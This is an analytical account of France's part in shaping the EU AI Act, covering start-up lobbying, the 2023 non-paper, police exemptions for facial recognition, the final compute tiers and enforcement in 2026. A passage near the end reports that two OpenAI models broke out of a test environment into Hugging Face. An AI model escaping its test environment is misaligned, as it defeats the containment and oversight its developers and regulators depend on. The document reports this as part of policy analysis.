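Critics of the non-paper blamed two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Both had well-documented access to politicians. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company was founded. Representatives of Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also dined with Macron at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next, but he did not say that the announcement concerned the AI Act.

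Cédric O was the most direct link between Mistral and the government. He advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, and he and Mensch both sat on the generative AI committee that Borne set up in September. He had helped launch the open letter from the 150 companies and wrote that the rules for foundation models would in effect ban European ones. France's transparency authority, the HATVP, had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

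He told the 2026 inquiry under oath that his views had not changed at all, but as a minister in 2022 he had called for more regulation of AI, even if that meant a different framework from the American one. These positions are compatible if he meant regulating how AI is used, and he told the inquiry that he still favoured strict rules for AI aimed at children. His claim that the provisions he objected to had appeared in September 2023 is harder to accept, because Parliament had adopted its duties for foundation models in June, though it may be true of the stricter upper tier. He did not testify about any contacts with Barrot.

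The evidence on Aleph Alpha is stronger. Corporate Europe Observatory counts twelve meetings between the company and German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and Habeck, from June to November 2023. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended a cabinet retreat in August. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models, as the German government later argued.

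Corporate Europe Observatory concludes from these contacts that the two companies "tipped the scales". This inference is plausible for Germany, but the timing makes it harder to establish for France. Barrot was already defending the distinction between uses and models in mid-June, when Mistral was a few weeks old, and Microsoft had made the same case to the Commission in March. Mistral may have hardened a view the government already held, or given it the reason to fight for that view in November.

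Mistral's claim to stand for European independence looked weaker after February 2024, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested 15 million euros. Microsoft's president said the talks had taken some months, and Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concluded that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament suspected that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf and asked the Commission to investigate, but the overlap does not show that it was.

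### Barrot and the paper

The non-paper bears the names of three countries but no minister, so it does not show who in Paris wrote or approved it. Its main argument is the one Barrot had made at VivaTech. But in June he had also criticised Parliament's text for leaving out intellectual property and disinformation, and the three governments asked for nothing on either subject. If Barrot helped shape the paper, he either dropped those demands or failed to get them included.

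Barrot defended the government's conduct in the Senate on 20 December. The centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly said that O and Mistral had influenced the French position to weaken the law, and she raised O's financial interest in the company. According to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023), Barrot replied that preventing conflicts of interest among former ministers was the HATVP's job. He denied that France had become a spokesperson for private interests, and said the government had listened to everyone and followed only the general interest. He was entitled to refer the question of O's conduct to the HATVP, but he could have said himself what Mistral had asked of his government.

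### Was the French position consistent?

France endorsed the Bletchley texts on 1 and 2 November, and a week later it was opposing binding rules for foundation models. The two positions were legally consistent because the Bletchley commitments were not binding and left each country to choose its own laws. *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, published by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, notes that Britain and the United States later evaluated the most advanced models for national security risks without imposing governance measures in advance. France could likewise say that it supported testing and international research but did not want to write untested rules into European law.

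The reasoning in the two texts is harder to reconcile. At Bletchley, France had agreed that catastrophic harm could come from the models' own capabilities, but in the non-paper it said the inherent risks lay in applications "rather than in the technology itself". Germany and Italy also endorsed both texts. The tier that the three countries rejected was meant for much the same models that the summit had singled out as the most dangerous, and its outside vetting resembled the external evaluations they had just welcomed.

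Le Maire's remark that nobody knew the long-term risks could have justified caution about the models as well as caution about rules, but France used it only to argue for caution about rules. If the three governments had accepted compulsory outside testing for the few most powerful models and opposed everything else, they could have protected Mistral, at least for the time being, and kept to what they had said at Bletchley.

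## Police use of AI, the December 2023 deal and the final AI Act

While France was arguing for looser rules on foundation models, it was also trying to keep its police and security services as free as possible to use AI. This second demand drew less attention in 2023 because the governments discussed it behind closed doors. Most of the evidence comes from more than 100 records of Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU. The journalists' consortium Investigate Europe obtained the records, and Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) published the findings in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, days before the act's first bans took effect.

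### What France wanted for its police

On 18 November 2022, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The Council's position, settled that day, exempted AI for the military, defence and national security, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. *Council to vote on EU AI Act*, by the digital rights campaign group EDRi, traces the national security exemption to France's Council presidency in the first half of 2022, before Barrot took office. Eight other countries, including Italy and Sweden, later backed the French position.

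The act puts conditions, such as authorisation and registration, on police use of facial recognition in public places. Because of the exclusion, none of them apply if a state invokes national security, even if a private company does the work. A source in the European Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle over the exclusion was one of the toughest "and we lost it".

The national security exclusion removes the act's safeguards but does not authorise anything, so the three journalists go too far in warning that police with national security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told them that national and constitutional laws still protect people's rights. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice has held private companies to EU law even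 when they keep data for national security purposes. But courts usually step in after a violation, while the act's conditions apply beforehand.

On 24 November 2023 the French government told the Council in a note that it wanted to keep the possibility of searching for a person "expressing a religious belief or political opinion", for instance by wearing a badge or accessory, when that person was involved in violent extremism or presented a terrorist risk. Without that condition, the government would have been requesting political policing. Even with it, a camera system has to check everyone in view for the badge to find the suspect, and the police would decide who presented a risk.

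Parliament wanted to ban software that sorts people by such characteristics unless they had consented. The Council's counter-proposal, published in full in Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, would have allowed it where the characteristics had a direct link with a specific crime or threat. The drafters suggested "certain religiously and politically motivated crimes" as examples. This is close to the French note, but it does not prove that France wrote the proposal.

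France also wanted police to be able to use real-time facial recognition for more offences, as did Italy, Hungary and four other countries at a meeting in late November. The Council proposed a list of 19 offences, including arson and trafficking in cultural goods, and the final law lists 16.

On 15 November the French delegation had argued to the ambassadors for wider use on economic grounds, warning that companies might otherwise move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role". The government was making much the same argument about foundation models that month. The published extracts attribute these positions to France or its delegation, and none of them mentions Barrot.

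### The trilogue of 6 to 8 December

On 5 December, the day before the last scheduled trilogue, Barrot told reporters that there were "too many significant points to cover in one night" and that another trilogue would be fine, according to Reuters' *More talks required on AI rules even if there is a deal* (2023). He said biometric surveillance and general-purpose AI needed more work. Delay was less of a threat to France than to Parliament's negotiators, who risked failing to pass the law before the European elections.

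The first session of talks began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and ran for 22 hours, during which negotiators provisionally settled the rules for foundation models. All providers would have to publish a summary of their training data, and the makers of higher-risk models would also have to evaluate them, protect them against cyberattacks and monitor systemic risks. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* placed the result close to the Commission's attempted compromise between the Spanish presidency's two tiers and the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted.

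Negotiating the bans took longer. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that the exhausted negotiators had started on them only at six in the morning, after a night of talks. IAPP (2023), the privacy professionals' association, listed among the open issues a broad exemption for military and defence AI, requested by a group of countries led by France.

Parliament's negotiators were also divided. Henning, citing the news site Euractiv, reported that Dragoș Tudorache, who led the negotiation for Parliament with Brando Benifei, had supported the Council's demands for a time. Benifei resisted them, and Parliament's team eventually drew up its own list with more bans.

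The negotiators resumed at 9 a.m. on Friday and reached a deal shortly before midnight. Agence Europe thought Parliament's approach had prevailed on foundation models and called the security provisions a victory for the Council. With prior authorisation, police may use real-time biometric identification in public to find victims, prevent terrorist attacks or locate people suspected of crimes listed in the Act. In an emergency, they may deploy a high-risk tool that has not yet passed its conformity assessment. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, as the Council had wanted.

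Maggiore and colleagues found that the final text exempts the police from the ban on sorting people by religion or political opinion, although the first reports had suggested that Parliament had won the ban it wanted.

Barrot was right that one night would not be enough, but the negotiators extended the same trilogue instead of holding another. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, celebrated the deal that night in a statement, *The European AI Act is here!* (Breton, 2023). He complained that companies "backed by non-EU countries" had tried to discourage the EU from regulating, with arguments such as "let developers self-regulate". He did not mention that Germany, France and Italy, the EU's three most populous countries, had proposed self-regulation less than three weeks earlier.

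### Macron's criticism and the vote of 2 February

Macron criticised the deal in Toulouse on 11 December. According to the Financial News Agency, he said it was never a good idea to regulate faster and harder than competitors if Europe ended up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He feared that the EU would have the world's strictest rules for foundation models, while Britain, which he considered France's equal in AI, would have none. France, Germany and Italy were reportedly discussing whether to seek changes or block the law.

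Germany's position decided whether opponents could block the agreement. Blocking such a law in the Council takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. On 30 January 2024, the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that Germany would support the agreement. Italy and Austria still had concerns, but even with France they were too few to block it.

Coreper approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, though the outcome remained uncertain until the very end, Kroet reported in *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act*. Barrot had left the digital post three weeks earlier. "Bercy", as the economy ministry is known, spoke for France and said that the French position had become favourable "because we have been heard".

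Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France obtained regular updates to the threshold above which a model may count as a systemic risk. France also obtained a mention of business secrecy in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, and later Commission acts would have to take that secrecy into account. The definition of the most powerful models did not change.

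These gains were modest and depended heavily on how the Commission would apply the law. When the Council adopted the act in May 2024, France attached a statement repeating its support for a declaration the Commission had made at the February meeting (Council of the EU, *Projeto de Regulamento do Parlamento Europeu e do Conselho*, 2024). The Commission had promised to update the criteria for classifying models and to provide a template for the training-data summaries that would balance trade secrets against copyright.

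The demand for secrecy is in tension with Barrot's view in 2023 that AI companies should pay authors. Authors can hardly claim payment if they do not know that a company has used their work, so summaries that reveal less make claims harder.

### How the law differs from the non-paper

The final law departs from the November non-paper on each of its main points:

| | The non-paper | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
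| Documents | A model card for every foundation model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Tiers | One | Basic duties for all models, stricter ones for those with systemic risk |
| Codes | A substitute for legal duties | A voluntary way to show compliance |
| Sanctions | None at first | Fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The documents are the closest match. A model card would have contained much of the same information as the technical documentation, but not the other two items.

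The second tier is the biggest change from the non-paper, which proposed only disclosure. The act requires the maker of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents to the Commission.

France got some of what it wanted. Most models carry only the lighter duties, and open-source models below the upper tier are exempt from some of those. Mistral had released its first model as open source. Fines for model providers started a year after the duties did, which resembles the observation period in the non-paper, except that the law fixed its end date.

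The law divides the tiers by the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers estimate this total as about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, every parameter requires about two operations when the model processes the text and four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the model.

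For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the sum is

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23,

or about a twelfth of the threshold. Its maker would have only the basic duties, and would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach the upper tier with a model of the same size. But a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold.

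This explains why France cared so much about updates. As companies train larger models on more data, a fixed threshold covers more of them, perhaps including French ones, and raising it would exempt some. But the promise of updates did not guarantee an increase. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, the same reasoning would support lowering the threshold.

### Barrot's account in January 2025

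About a week after Investigate Europe published the Coreper records, Barrot, by then foreign minister, explained the French position in answer to a question from Ugo Bernalicis, a deputy of La France insoumise. Bernalicis had addressed the question to Élisabeth Borne, who had been prime minister in 2023.

The Assemblée nationale's record, *Directive européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle*, shows that Bernalicis attributed the November note to the general secretariat for European affairs, which coordinates French positions in the EU. He quoted the passage about religious belief and political opinion but left out the condition about violent extremism and terrorist risk. He also cited a source who said that France was the only country to ask for a total exclusion, although the Coreper records show that eight others supported the French position. Barrot could have corrected him on either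 point but did not.

He said he opposed some provisions of the act because they would have damaged France's and Europe's ability to have their own AI tools, leaving them dependent on American and Chinese ones. He opposed others because they would have let the EU make rules on national security, which is the member states' responsibility. He said France had therefore asked for exemptions, as it always did in such cases. He added that whoever designs a tool has more influence over its use than whoever regulates it.

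The second reason is sound, since the EU treaties leave national security to each country, but it does not explain why France wanted a longer list of offences for facial recognition. That list governs ordinary criminal investigations, an area where the EU already legislates.

Bernalicis replied that the act banned ethnic, religious, political and trade-union profiling because the risks were unacceptable, and that the government was prepared to leave these practices to the state. Barrot called out "No!", and the exchange ended because Bernalicis had run out of time. Barrot had explained who should make the rules but had not answered Bernalicis's question about whether the state should use these practices at all.

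### The rules in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models, as the final law calls foundation models, have applied since 2 August 2025. The code of practice came out three weeks earlier. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the most advanced models. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, much like the model card of 2023 but now used to meet a legal duty.

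Mistral and Aleph Alpha were among the first to sign the code, along with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). Meta refused, saying that the code restricted innovation, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral's signature suggests that it could live with the version of the rules that passed, but does not refute Cédric O's warning that the rules would in effect ban European models, because he was attacking stricter drafts.

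A company that does not sign the code must prove in another way that it complies. Signing does not fully protect a company either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards, the EU's official technical norms, give a company a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested any such standards for models.

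In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council revised the act through the "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The EU now enforces the rules for models, while most of the rules for high-risk uses have yet to apply, which is nearly the reverse of what the three governments proposed in 2023.

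From 2 December 2026, the omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The SREN law punishes the person who shows a sexual deepfake, but this ban also applies to companies that market a system without reasonable safeguards against making one.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for AI models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its market access and fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

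On 24 August the AI Office, the Commission department in charge of these rules, sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that makers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report its provider, much as the three governments had proposed in 2023.

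The first serious test came from the United States in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

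Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter sent to EU leaders that month. Its signatories, including The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They object that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check the computing power and test results that companies report.
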